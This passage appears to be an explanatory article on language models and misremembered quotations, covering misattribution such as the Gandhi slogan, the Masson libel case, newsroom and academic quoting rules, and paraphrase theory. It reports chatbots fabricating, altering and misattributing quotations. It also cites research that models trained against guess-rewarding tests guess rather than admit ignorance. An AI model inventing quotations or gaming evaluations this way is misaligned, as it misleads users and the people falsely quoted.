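# How language models should handle paraphrased or half-remembered quotations from real people

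## What a quotation claims, and how it can be wrong

People often ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to identify who said a line, recall its exact wording, or suggest a fitting one from someone famous. Suppose someone writing a graduation speech types, "What's the Gandhi line about being the change? I need his exact words." This is a half-remembered quotation, a line whose meaning someone recalls but whose wording, speaker or source is uncertain. A chatbot can immediately answer "Be the change you wish to see in the world" and credit Gandhi, and the line will probably go into the speech.

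Gandhi probably didn't coin the slogan. *"Be the Change." On the Misattributed Origins of a Popular Slogan* (Denizet-Lewis, 2026) traces it to Arleen Lorrance, a Brooklyn high school teacher who coined "Be the change you want to see happen" in the early 1970s and made it the first of six principles for a program at her school. Gandhi had written something similar in 1913, that if people could change themselves, "the tendencies in the world would also change". *Gandhi-Attributed Quote* (O'Toole, 2017), a note announcing the Quote Investigator website's entry on the saying, lists the 1913 passage as a precursor and credits fellow researchers with finding citations from 1974 and 1975. The speechwriter's version roughly matches what Gandhi meant, but its wording is nearly Lorrance's.

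Mistakes like this have reached print. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 quotations that did not hold up in a book that had gone through five rounds of editing, and blames AI for them.

### What the quotation marks add

A writer who quotes someone directly claims that a named person said or wrote those exact words on a particular occasion, even if the writer never names the occasion. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), a case about a psychoanalyst who objected to quotations in a magazine profile, the U.S. Supreme Court said that quotation marks indicate the speaker's own statement and not "a paraphrase or other indirect interpretation by an author". The Court explained that this matters because readers who have the speaker's own words can draw their own conclusions and check the writer's, instead of relying on the writer's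 characterization.

None of this depends on whether the quoted statement is true. One of the Court's examples was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. A reporter who quotes it must be right that Lennon said it, but need not determine whether the Beatles were more popular.

The Supreme Court accepted that reporters tidy a speaker's grammar, and said readers expect "nearly verbatim" reports. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sets a stricter standard: the exact words, in the same order, from the right person. The toolkit is a guide to chatbot errors from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters. Its standard does not cover the occasion on which the words were said. As the Court pointed out, even a word-for-word quotation can distort the speaker's meaning when it is taken out of context.

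Readers don't always take quotation marks to mean that the speaker said those exact words. The Court's examples include a made-up conversation in a television review and a book that admits to recreating conversations from memory. The second example matters for language models because it suggests that a plain warning can change what readers take the marks to mean. Without one, a chatbot answer that consists of a sentence in quotation marks and a famous name gives the reader no reason to take it as a reconstruction.

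An attributed paraphrase states what a named person said or holds, in someone else's words and without quotation marks. An example is "Gandhi wrote that the world would change if people changed themselves." The writer is still making claims about the person and the content, but not about the exact wording.

A small difference between a paraphrase and the original wording can matter. The Martin Luther King, Jr. Memorial in Washington once carried the inscription "I was a drum major for justice, peace and righteousness". King's own passage, which The Washington Times (2013) printed in full, opens with a condition: "if you want to say that I was a drum major". Few people would deny that the inscription caught the essence of the original, according to the National Park Service's *Removed "Drum Major" Quote*, but a reader who stresses the "I" could reasonably hear arrogance in it. The line was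 later removed. The paraphrase might have been acceptable in a guidebook, but every other inscription on the monument was a direct quotation, so visitors would have taken this one for King's own wording.

An attributed statement can still be false without quotation marks. In a Delaware fee dispute, a lawyer filed a brief that contained AI-fabricated quotations from court decisions. After the other side objected, he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the sentences, leaving a set of false paraphrases. The judge, Will (2026), gave an example in her letter to the parties in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* The corrected brief still credited one decision with a principle about the financial stakes of fiduciaries, but that decision concerned the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and contained no such principle. Brinsa (2026) reports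 in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer later had to pay $2,500.

Between the two forms lies partial quotation, in which only a phrase stands in quotation marks. Linguists call it mixed quotation. Maier (2021), in *Mixed Quotation*, works from the sentence: Quine said that quotation "has a certain anomalous feature". As a first approximation, the sentence is true only if two things hold together:

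1. Quine said that quotation has a certain anomalous feature (the content).
2. Quine uttered the very phrase "has a certain anomalous feature" (the wording).

The approximation fails when the phrase contains a word like "my". If Mary said that fancy restaurants are "not my cup of tea", "my" refers to Mary, not the person quoting her. Maier therefore prefers a gloss such as "what Mary referred to as 'not my cup of tea'". Either way, a partial quotation can be wrong about the content or the phrase.

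Partial quotation is useful for someone with a patchy memory, who can put quotation marks around the few words they are sure of and paraphrase the rest, but it easily goes wrong. In one case from the BBC and EBU toolkit, Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had said of the trade conflict with the United States, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets fairly reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war, with only the adjective in quotation marks. ChatGPT then quoted him as saying "stupid trade war", a phrase he had not used.

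### Four ways to get it wrong

The toolkit grew out of a study in which staff at 22 public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in June and July 2025. The companion report, EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), has a chapter on how accurate the direct quotations were. The toolkit sorts errors in direct quotation into four kinds. The examples below use an imaginary mayor, Ada Brandt, who told a council meeting, "The bridge will open before the first snow."

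| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quotation | No original exists | Mayor Brandt said, "A city without bridges is an island of regrets." |
| Altered quotation | The words only partly match what the person said | Mayor Brandt said, "The bridge will definitely open before winter." |
| Wrong or misleading speaker | The words are real but the credit is wrong or misleading | Deputy Mayor Okafor said, "The bridge will open before the first snow." |
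| Not marked as a quotation | Someone's exact words appear with no sign that they are a quotation | The bridge will open before the first snow. (The chatbot gives this as its own sentence.) |

Some fabricated quotations are blatant. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity invented one quotation from a trade union and another from the city council, and put one of them under the heading "Key quotes". Altered quotations are probably harder to catch, because a reader who checks will find something close to the line and may stop there. In an answer about Türkiye, Perplexity reproduced the opening of a European Parliament statement but changed the end, so that a refusal to negotiate became a judgment on Türkiye's record. The Parliament had said that the criteria for EU membership "are not up for negotiation", but Perplexity quoted it as saying that they "remain unmet".

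Misattribution means crediting words to the wrong person, often someone famous. An attribution can also mislead without being false. In an answer about Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without saying that this person was a cousin of U.S. Vice President JD Vance.

Unlike the other errors, missing quotation marks leave the words accurate, but the reader cannot tell whose they are. An evaluator at the American broadcaster NPR thought this could count as plagiarism. Anyone who omits the marks to avoid misquoting a source risks this error, because the remembered words may happen to be exact, which would make the supposed paraphrase an unmarked quotation.

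The four kinds of error can overlap, as the BBC and EBU toolkit notes. The speechwriter's line, for example, is both a slightly altered quotation from Lorrance under the wrong name and a loose paraphrase of Gandhi in quotation marks. None of the four covers the right words from the right person on the wrong occasion, as when an answer presents a remark from a politician's youth as current policy. That error would fall under the toolkit's separate sections on chronology and context.

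### Where the words come from

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, a loop that *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out for non-specialists. The probability of a whole sentence of *n* tokens is the product of the steps:

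P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where P(t₂ | t₁) means the probability of the second token given the first.

A language model generates a quotation one token at a time, like any other text, without looking up the original. After the words "Gandhi said" and an opening quotation mark, it assigns high probability to whatever tended to follow such openings in its training text. If that text repeated one line many thousands of times under Gandhi's name, the most probable continuation may be that line, word for word, whether or not Gandhi ever said it. If the training text mostly discussed his ideas, the most probable continuation may be a new sentence that fits those ideas and sounds like him. The same procedure produces both sentences and they look alike on the page, so a fluent sentence in quotation marks is no evidence that the model has stored an original.

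A small error in a quotation can also lead to more errors. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* relays AI researcher Yann LeCun's criticism that errors accumulate when a model builds on its own output. If a model substitutes one word in a quotation, it predicts the following words from text that includes the substitute, so the rest of the sentence may fit that word instead of the original.

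*REAL* (2025), a paper on steering models toward truthful answers, gives examples from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model far behind today's best. Asked what Sarah Palin said about Russia during the 2008 campaign, the model answered that she had called Russia "no longer our enemy". The reference answer was her remark about being able to see Russia from land in Alaska. Asked who said "I cannot tell a lie", it named George Washington and the cherry tree story, but the reference answer was Mason Locke Weems, the biographer who popularized that story. Newer models have the same weakness with references, which also have a strict form. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), 35.3% of responses from the five models first released in 2026, working without web search, were fabricated references.

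*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students in a hard exam. Most tests of models give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score, and developers who optimize for such tests end up with models that guess instead of admitting that they do not know. Models can guess in the same way when asked for someone's exact words.

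All of this describes quoting from memory, where the model produces a quotation from what it learned in training, without the source text in its input. A model can also quote from a source text that the user pasted or a search tool fetched. Researchers call the first approach parametric, after the parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), and the second non-parametric. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and found 126 non-parametric approaches and 25 parametric ones.

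When the source is in its input, a language model still predicts the quotation token by token, but it is now very likely to copy the exact words. Unless a separate program pastes the passage in, nothing guarantees a perfect copy or the right name beside it. ChatGPT once credited Zelensky with describing a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" while citing an article that correctly attributed the words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko.

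A quotation can come from a model's memory even when a link appears under it. In what Schreieder and colleagues call post-generation attribution, the system writes its answer first and searches for supporting evidence afterwards.

### Three answers for the speechwriter

There are three main views of what a model should do with a request like the one about Gandhi:

- It should put words in quotation marks only after checking them against a source, and otherwise tell the user that it cannot supply the exact wording.
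- It should give the sense of what the person said as a faithful paraphrase under the person's name, without quotation marks.
- It should give the wording as best it remembers it, with a statement of doubt that tells the user whether the wording, the speaker or the source is uncertain.

Much of the disagreement depends on how accurately models reproduce quotations. If they reliably reproduce famous lines word for word, refusing to quote from memory withholds much of what users want. If they retain the meaning but not the wording, paraphrasing seems better, unless they also get the speaker wrong, in which case a paraphrase attributes a view to the wrong person. And if a model can misquote an article it has just retrieved, a search tool isn't enough to support a rule about checked sources.

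A statement of doubt is useful only if it appears where the model is likely to be wrong. That depends on calibration, the match between how confident a model is, or sounds, and how often it is right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews explanations of why models make things up, reports that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. They therefore seem to have some usable signal of their own uncertainty. But the paper also reports that training on human ratings rewards answers people like, including answers that agree with them, so a model may accept a wrong name that the user supplied. The paper also cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. If that is right, some false quotations will get through under any policy, and choosing a policy partly means deciding which errors are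 easiest to notice and repair.

The remaining questions are about the effects on people. Does a false quotation mainly hurt the person who never said it, or the readers who believe it? How much does a user lose by getting a paraphrase, or nothing, when they asked for the exact words? And does a warning stay with the quotation when someone copies it? The speechwriter can read a careful note about Gandhi and Lorrance, paste only the line, and deliver it to graduates as Gandhi's.

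## The case for quoting only from a checked source

On the strictest view, a language model should use quotation marks only when it has the original words in front of it. Readers expect words in quotation marks to be exactly what the person said, and nobody should use the marks without checking the wording. A model that quotes from memory hasn't checked, so it should leave the marks off until it has found the text.

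On this view, quoting from memory is a mistake even when the words are right. A reporter who makes up a quotation has still made it up, even if the person turns out to have said it. The comparison fits a little less well when a line appeared thousands of times in a model's training data, and how much less depends on how much wording models retain.

The BBC and EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* comes close to this position. It requires a direct quotation to give the right person's exact words in the same order. It also calls for appropriate sourcing with every direct quotation, because no human editor looks at a chatbot's answer before the user does. It is stricter about quotation than about paraphrase because a verbatim quotation can bring legal liability and readers expect it to be much more exact.

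Legal risk is a real reason to check quotations, but it applies to only some of them. PBS's *Handle Quotations with Care*, a memo for producers at the American public broadcaster, warns that a fabricated quotation, or an exact one taken out of context, can support a defamation claim. The Australian Government Style Manual's *Quotation marks* page tells civil servants that people have sued writers and publishers over inaccurate quotations. But nobody is likely to sue over the Gandhi line. Readers expect every quotation to be exact, harmful or harmless, so that expectation is the main reason to quote only from a checked source.

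A workable strict rule also has to define what counts as a source. The toolkit's standard in one place is that a quotation should match the cited source, and in another that it should contain the exact words the person said. A quotation can meet the first standard and fail the second if the source is wrong. For example, a model could copy "Be the change you wish to see in the world" perfectly from a website that wrongly attributes it to Gandhi. The natural candidates for a source are the original speech, letter, book or recording, or a publication that cites the original.

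### What newsrooms allow

News organizations don't fully agree on what "exact" means in practice. Suppose the imaginary Mayor Brandt had actually said, "The bridge, you know, it don't open after the first snow, it opens before."

*Telling the Story*, the Associated Press' account of its standards, rules out correcting a quotation, even its grammar. A reporter can paraphrase a quotation that is too clumsy to print, provided the paraphrase is completely true to the original. If the meaning is too unclear to paraphrase, the reporter should drop the quotation. Ellipses should be rare.

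Reuters' *Standards & Values* calls quotations "sacrosanct" but allows slightly more editing. Reporters may delete a redundant word or clause if the sense stays the same, so "you know" could go. Correcting a grammatical error "may be valid", so "don't" might become "doesn't". Reporters may not reword a whole phrase. Neither agency would let a reporter print "The bridge will open before winter" in quotation marks.

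Part of the reason for leaving grammar alone is fairness. A former correspondent, writing for the Canadian Journalism Foundation, recalled wondering why a premier's garbled sentence should be cleaned up and a fisherman's should not. Reuters addresses the same worry through paraphrase, because it thinks reporters should neither polish people's speech nor expose them to ridicule. The Online News Association's *Quotations* guide, mainly by the ethicist Stephen Ward, allows more editing for comprehension, but it too recommends making as few changes as possible, and using another quotation or a paraphrase if the first would need heavy editing.

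Two of the rules fit language models especially well, although they were written for people. PBS tells producers not to build a composite sentence out of fragments from different parts of an interview, even if the result sounds like something the speaker might have said. A producer may cut from one complete thought to a later one, with a visible or audible signal, but should not break up the subject, verb and object of a sentence or swap in parts from elsewhere. A model trained on many of someone's remarks can easily produce this kind of composite, and nothing in the output shows where the fragments were joined.

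The other rule concerns translation. Reuters warns that if a French politician gives an interview to an American newspaper, a reporter who translates the printed English back into French will almost certainly get the words wrong, so it recommends fewer quotations and more reported speech. A chatbot user who asks in French what the politician said may get a back-translation without knowing it. Under the strict view, a model can't use an English article as a source for French wording, even if it has the article open.

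Most of these rules assume that the reporter has notes or a recording and is deciding how much to print. A model without a source is in a worse position. The nearest rule, from an AP Stylebook passage that the Canadian Journalism Foundation reproduces, is that a reporter who doubts a quotation should ask the speaker about it or not use it. A chatbot generally can't ask the speaker, so under this rule it should not use the quotation. The Associated Press has also told staff to treat anything from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material", so a quotation from a chatbot would be, at best, a tip to follow up.

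### What scholars have to mark

Academic style guides allow more changes than AP does, as long as the writer marks them. Most manuals require writers to reproduce a passage exactly, including its punctuation, according to the George Mason University Writing Center's *Direct Quotation*. They also provide ways to mark exceptions. Suppose Mayor Brandt had also put her promise in writing, on page 4 of a council report.

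| Signal | What it tells the reader | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Square brackets | The writer added or replaced these words | "The [Mill Street] bridge will open before the first snow." |
| Ellipsis | The writer left something out here | "The bridge will open …" |
| [sic] | The mistake is in the original | "The bridge will open befor [sic] the first snow." |
| "Emphasis added" | The italics are the writer's | "The bridge *will* open before the first snow" (emphasis added). |
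| Page number | Where to find the words | (Brandt, 2026, p. 4) |
| "Quoted in" or "as cited in" | The writer has not read the original | (Brandt, quoted in Okafor, 2026) |

A marked change can still mislead. The ellipsis in the table is correctly placed but removes the deadline, which was the newsworthy part. The Australian Government Style Manual gives a starker pair of examples, based on a speaker who says he doesn't agree with a proposal because more research is needed. A writer may stop after "proposal" and add an ellipsis, but may not end the quotation there as if the sentence were complete, and certainly may not drop the "don't".

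Defenders of the strict view could make more of these signals. Each one describes how the printed words relate to the original, so a writer can use it honestly only with the original at hand. A model quoting from memory can't check whether it has skipped a clause, so it can't place an ellipsis reliably. Nor can it check whether an odd spelling is the author's or its own. It can print a page number, but a remembered page number needs checking as much as the remembered words do. The UCD Library's *APA Style Guide*, which explains the style of the American Psychological Association (APA), puts the author, year and page number beside every short quotation. The page number lets a reader find the passage quickly and see whether the writer copied it correctly.

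Most people meet famous quotations second-hand, and scholars also have a convention for citing such lines. In Modern Language Association (MLA) style, a writer who takes a quotation from someone else's book puts "qtd. in" before the book they consulted. SFU Library's *Citing indirect sources* advises finding the original if possible, because it gives the full context. The APA equivalent is "as cited in", and Himmelfarb Library's *APA Citation Style, 7th edition* explains that the phrase means the writer has not read the original research.

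This convention makes the strict view less demanding than it looks, because the model doesn't need access to an archive. If it has read only a recent article about the slogan, it can tell the speechwriter that Arleen Lorrance coined "Be the change you want to see happen", as quoted in that article. The reader then knows that the model checked the article, not the original source.

### Who answers for the attribution

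A more radical argument concerns responsibility. In *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, a letter to *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Radu and Rocher (2026) argue that language models are not authors and cannot be held accountable for the choices developers and users make. Researchers who use generated text must answer for every claim in it and make sure ideas are credited to the people who had them.

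Careless authors who cite famous figures and overlook the original source credit the wrong person and show a poor grasp of the field. Radu and Rocher are particularly concerned that this disproportionately harms groups that already get less credit. Research led by women, for instance, tends to get fewer citations than comparable research led by men. The Gandhi slogan fits this pattern, with Lorrance as the overlooked source. A model that picks the name most often attached to a sentence would tend to repeat such mistakes.

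Radu and Rocher are writing about scholarly citation, so applying their argument to chatbots requires inference. It seems to imply that a private check by the model is not enough. If the model can't be accountable, its assurance that it has verified a quotation doesn't relieve the user of responsibility for checking it. To do that, the user needs the passage itself with a few sentences around it, the speaker, the occasion, and a link or page reference. The model should also look for earlier and less famous users of the line instead of stopping at the first well-known name.

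The letter's accountability argument doesn't fully support the strict view. It would apply equally to a model that never misquoted anyone, and if the user is responsible for everything anyway, the model could offer a remembered line as a lead and leave the checking to the user. The rule "no quotation marks without a source" also depends on the assumption that users often won't check. That seems very likely. Rosenbaum's false quotations got past his editors, and the lawyer in the Delaware case filed his with a court.

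### People break the rule too

Journalists profess the same strict standard for quotations, although one objection to holding language models to it is that people don't meet it. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that the press could change quotations and sometimes even fabricate them, in the case that the Supreme Court later decided as *Masson*. The Los Angeles Times' *Wide Respect for Sanctity of the Spoken Word* found that most journalists did not want that freedom. Bill Kovach, who ran the Nieman Foundation for Journalism, said that if quotations mean nothing, "you might as well eliminate the definition of a quotation mark."

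Newsroom practice was looser. *How much tampering with quotations can journalists ethically do?*, an older case study from Indiana University Media School, found few formal rules and no written policy at *The New York Times*. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* prohibited changing quotations except to fix minor grammatical errors that would confuse readers or make the speaker look foolish, but one of its own reporters complained that colleagues used the rule to justify altering many quotations. In *Supreme Court decides on the rules of the quotation game*, the investigative reporter Steve Weinberg (1991) writes that every journalist he knew who had been quoted without a chance to review the article later complained of being misquoted or taken out of context. This evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from people who know how quotation is supposed to work. Weinberg's remedy was to show sources their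 quotations before publication, which sometimes caught errors and sometimes got him better quotations.

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error. In this literature, a "quotation" is any claim with a reference attached, usually in the citing author's own words, and a "quotation error" means that the source does not support the claim. Direct quotation is rare in the sciences, and the estimate does not measure whether words inside quotation marks are exact.

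Baethge and Jergas updated their work a decade later in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025). They combined 46 studies that had compared a total of 32,074 quotations with their sources, and estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About half of the errors were major, meaning that the source seriously failed to support the claim. One early study found authors who claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A typical minor error was "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also counted it as an error to cite a review article for a finding that the review had taken from another source, a practice that "as cited in" is meant to disclose.

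The fall from 25.4% to 16.9% reflects a change in how errors were counted and does not mean that authors became more careful. Some of the older studies reported only how many references they had checked, although authors often cite the same reference more than once (1.56 times on average, where the studies gave figures). If 100 references are cited 156 times and 25 of those citations are wrong, dividing by references gives an error rate of 25%, while dividing by citations gives 16%. When Baethge and Jergas applied the second method to the original 28 studies, the rate was 17.0%, and they found no trend over time in the full set. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, an independent recalculation, had already reported 14.5% after a similar correction. Individual studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

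Perhaps one referenced claim in six in medical journals is at least partly wrong, even though researchers are expected to have read what they cite. This weakens the strict view somewhat, because it suggests that a rule about sources doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them properly, and a model could fail in the same way. But the figure covers errors in referenced claims, not misquotations, so it doesn't show that scholars misquote people as often as chatbots fabricate quotations.

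Defenders of the strict view can reasonably reply that the high human error rate is a reason to insist on sources. Researchers could count these errors only because each claim came with a reference that someone else could look up. Any reader with access to the cited source can find and correct such an error, but a reader given a remembered quotation without a source has nothing to check it against.

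Newsroom history also gives a little support to quoting only from a checked source. The Los Angeles Times remarked in 1989 that journalists didn't want the freedom to alter quotations, at least "now that the tape recorder has come along". The standard apparently rose once checking became easy. A chatbot with web search can often look up a famous line in seconds, so it has less excuse for relying on memory than a reporter with a notebook once had.

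### When no source will open

The main drawback of the strict rule is that it fails users who make a reasonable request when the source is out of reach. If someone asks a chatbot without web access for the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, a current model very likely knows it word for word, but under the strict rule it can't put the sentence in quotation marks. Most people will find that absurd. The same problem arises when the only copy of an interview is behind a paywall, or when nobody ever put a transcript of a speech online. Even the BBC and EBU toolkit, which sets a high standard for quotations, lists refusing to answer legitimate news questions as a failure.

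Defenders can borrow a line from Reuters, "It's better to be late than wrong." That works for the speechwriter, who can wait a minute while the model searches or can open a library website. It works less well when no source will ever be accessible, because then the user never gets the quotation.

A model that withholds quotation marks can still help the user. It can say that it can't confirm the wording, suggest where the original is likely to be, and offer a few distinctive words to search for. The user can also paste in a text they own. These options are less convenient than an answer, and the model still suggests the speaker from memory, so it has to present the name as a guess.

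Some defenders might add that people need exact words less often than they think. According to Writing Commons, APA style generally prefers paraphrase and reserves direct quotation for definitions, exceptionally artful or precise phrasing, and passages whose wording the writer means to analyze. But people want famous quotations for their artful phrasing, and a graduation speech would be worse if it carefully summarized Gandhi's views on self-improvement instead of quoting him.

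Exempting famous quotations from the source check would be risky. Fame shows that many people have repeated a sentence, but that is also true of the best-known misquotations. The Gandhi slogan is about as famous as quotations get, and a model that relied on fame would confidently attribute it to the wrong person.

An exception for published texts with a settled wording is easier to defend. Austen's opening sentence appears in countless editions, where anyone can check it. Developers could go further and give the model a stored library of such texts, so that it could check quotations even without the web. The strict rule would then no longer disadvantage users in these cases. The library would help much less with remarks in interviews, speeches and conversations, where the wording is often uncertain and people are most likely to half-remember it.

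## The case for a faithful paraphrase under the person's name

Many remarks have no settled text for a model to check, and users often don't need the exact words. Someone who asks what Mayor Brandt promised about the bridge mostly wants to know when it will open. On the second view, a paraphrase needs to be faithful to the person's meaning, so a model may say "she argued that ..." whenever it knows what she argued. It leaves off the quotation marks because it can't be sure of her wording.

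Defenders of the strict rule recommend paraphrase only as a fallback when nobody can find the text. Supporters of faithful paraphrase consider it a complete answer, because it makes a claim about a real person that can be well founded even when the model doesn't have the source open.

### Saying the same thing in other words

What makes a report like this true? Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, works from the sentence "Galileo said that the earth moves". Galileo's words were Italian, so the English report contains none of them, yet it can be perfectly correct. Davidson, an American philosopher, reads the sentence as two separate utterances:

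Galileo said that. The earth moves.

The word "that" points to what the reporter says next. The report is true if Galileo once said something that matches it in meaning, which makes him and the reporter "samesayers". Once the reporter has uttered the words "The earth moves", Davidson can put the claim half-formally:

(∃x) (Galileo's utterance x and my last utterance make us samesayers)

where (∃x) means "there is at least one x such that". The reporter needs words "the same in import here and now as his then and there".

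This leaves a model a good deal of freedom, since it doesn't have to find the single right paraphrase. Biro (2021), in *What Galileo Said*, points out that samesaying relates utterances, not sentences, and that the two speakers' sentences need not be synonymous. Biro rejects part of Davidson's grammatical analysis, but the freedom doesn't depend on that part. Davidson himself holds that if there is one correct way to report a remark, there are others that differ substantially from it.

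Repeating the speaker's word can even make the report worse. Davidson imagines someone who says, "There's a hippopotamus in the refrigerator," and then explains that it is roundish and wrinkled and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. At some point it becomes wrong to report that he said there was a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, because he evidently means an orange. A direct quotation would still be accurate, but it would mislead most readers about what he meant.

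But a reporter can't freely replace a speaker's description with another that happens to fit the same thing. *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that Galileo said the earth moves, and the earth is the third planet from the sun, but it doesn't follow that he said the third planet from the sun moves. Similarly, suppose the first snow in Mayor Brandt's city fell on November 20. It would be false to report that she promised the bridge would open before November 20, because she never committed herself to a date. Language models know a great deal about most subjects, so they can easily slip facts like this into a paraphrase.

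Direct quotation may work differently. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in 1990 that quoting someone is a kind of demonstration, like imitating a friend's limp. A demonstration shows some features of the original and ignores others, so a storyteller who acts out an argument with a landlord may get the landlord's attitude right and most of his words wrong. The linguist Deborah Tannen goes further in *Introducing constructed dialogue*, arguing that dialogue in oral storytelling can't be exactly what people said unless the teller has memorized a transcript of a recording.

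For written answers, the demonstration theory favors paraphrase. A model that has kept someone's argument but not the wording can describe what the person said, but it has nothing reliable to demonstrate. The theory probably does justify loose quotation in conversation, where listeners hear a funny voice and know they are getting a performance. A chatbot's written answer gives no such signal, and it looks much more like a newspaper or a reference book than like a friend telling a story.

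### Memory for sense and memory for words

Most of the time, people remember the meaning of what they heard or read but not its exact wording. In a 1967 experiment by the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs, participants listened to passages and then judged whether a test sentence matched one they had heard. After as little as 160 syllables of further text, they still noticed changes in meaning but were poor at noticing changes in wording alone. *The impact of implicit scalar alternatives on the products of language comprehension* gives the example of someone who reads "The man was bitten by the dog" and may remember that a dog bit a man, but not that the sentence was in the passive. The same seems to hold over several days. Sacripante, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*, cite recent work in which people kept the gist of events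 more consistently than the details.

Readers may remember some of the exact wording, though. *Emotional Nuance Enhances Verbatim Retention of Written Materials* supports some researchers' view that readers store exact wording along with the gist.

In *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading* (Kuhbandner, 2020), participants read a 32-page book chapter once, without expecting a test. Kuhbandner then showed them pages either as they had read them or with one word replaced by a synonym. He found verbatim memories that lasted a week, although the participants were not aware of having them. Such memories are not much help to someone trying to quote a passage, who needs to know which words are right.

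The best-known test of remembered conversation outside the laboratory involves John Dean, President Nixon's White House counsel, who testified in detail about their Watergate conversations before anyone could compare his account with Nixon's secret tapes. When the psychologist Ulric Neisser made the comparison in 1981, he found that Dean had often misremembered even the gist of a particular conversation, though he had given the impression of remembering the gist and an occasional exact phrase. But the real conversations were just as incriminating as the ones Dean described. Belli, Schuman and Jackson (1997) summarize the result as a mixture of faithful descriptions and errors that reveal how people organize events in memory.

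Dean's case is evidence both for and against paraphrasing. He reported Nixon's words badly but was a good source for what Nixon was doing. However, a paraphrase such as "Nixon told me on that day that ..." would often have been false too. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) raise the same question about former FBI director James Comey, who quoted President Trump to the Senate as hoping that Comey could "let this go". They ask how literally anyone should take such a report when a possible obstruction charge might depend on it.

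Reporters also misremember wording, even when they are trying to quote. Adrienne Lehrer, a linguist at the University of Arizona, compared newspaper quotations with tape recordings in a study published in 1989. Deseret News' *The speaker said "greenery," but the newspaper quoted him as saying "landscaping"* gives her main figures:

- In national publications' reports of the 1984 presidential debates, 40% of quotations were not verbatim.
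- Arizona newspaper reporters and the university's own professional writers did far worse, with only 10% of their quotations verbatim.

Lehrer thought the errors were accidental and mostly trivial. One candidate asked, "Isn't the real question, will we be better off?" In print, this became a statement that the real question was whether we would be better off. Another writer made a more serious error by changing "Spanish" to "Mexican". Lehrer's explanation fits the laboratory finding that people briefly remember the words of a clause, then store its meaning instead to make room for the next one.

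Press quotations can still be inaccurate when anyone can replay the recording. In Language Log's *Approximate quotations* (2012), the linguist Mark Liberman checked press quotations from a Mitt Romney speech that C-SPAN had posted online the same day, and found that every one was only approximate. Romney had promised to restore "work into welfare". *USA Today* printed "work for welfare", *The Washington Post* "work in welfare" and the New York *Daily News* "work to welfare".

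These reports would not have misled anyone about Romney's position, and without quotation marks each would have been a good paraphrase. The best practical argument for the second view is that writers who get the meaning right but the words slightly wrong can avoid a false claim by removing the quotation marks. Whether models also preserve meaning better than wording is a separate empirical question.

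### Masson and the material change in meaning

American libel law has had to address quotations whose wording is wrong but whose meaning may be right. Jeffrey Masson was projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives until he publicly turned against Freud's theories and lost his job. Janet Malcolm interviewed him at length and profiled him in *The New Yorker* in 1983. One reviewer remarked that Masson's own words made him seem a grandiose egotist. Masson sued, claiming that he had never said many of the words attributed to him.

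Six passages were still in dispute when the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1991. There were more than 40 hours of tape, and none of the passages appeared on it in the same form. Malcolm said she had taken notes of other, unrecorded conversations, which Masson denied. Because the lower courts had dismissed the case without a trial, the justices had to assume that Masson was right about this, except where the tapes showed otherwise.

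| What Malcolm quoted | The closest passage on tape | Could a jury find a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior colleagues saw him as "like an intellectual gigolo" | They found him "a private asset but a public liability" | Yes |
| He would have made Freud's house "a place of sex, women, fun" | He called its library "priceless", and elsewhere talked of "great parties" there | Yes, but a "closer question" |
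| He changed his middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No |
| He said of a rude remark in a lecture, "I don't know why I put it in" | He put it in because it was true: "I really believe it" | Yes |
| Analysts would call him the greatest analyst "who ever lived" after Freud | He held a position that no other analyst held: "It's me alone" | Yes |
| He rejected a plea to keep silent because it was "the honorable thing" | The plea also held out the prospect that he would "save face" and perhaps get his job back | Yes |

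As a public figure, Masson had to prove that Malcolm had published a defamatory falsehood knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. He argued that any deliberate change to his words beyond correcting grammar and syntax was a knowing falsehood, because readers take quotation marks to mean that he said those words, and Malcolm knew that he hadn't.

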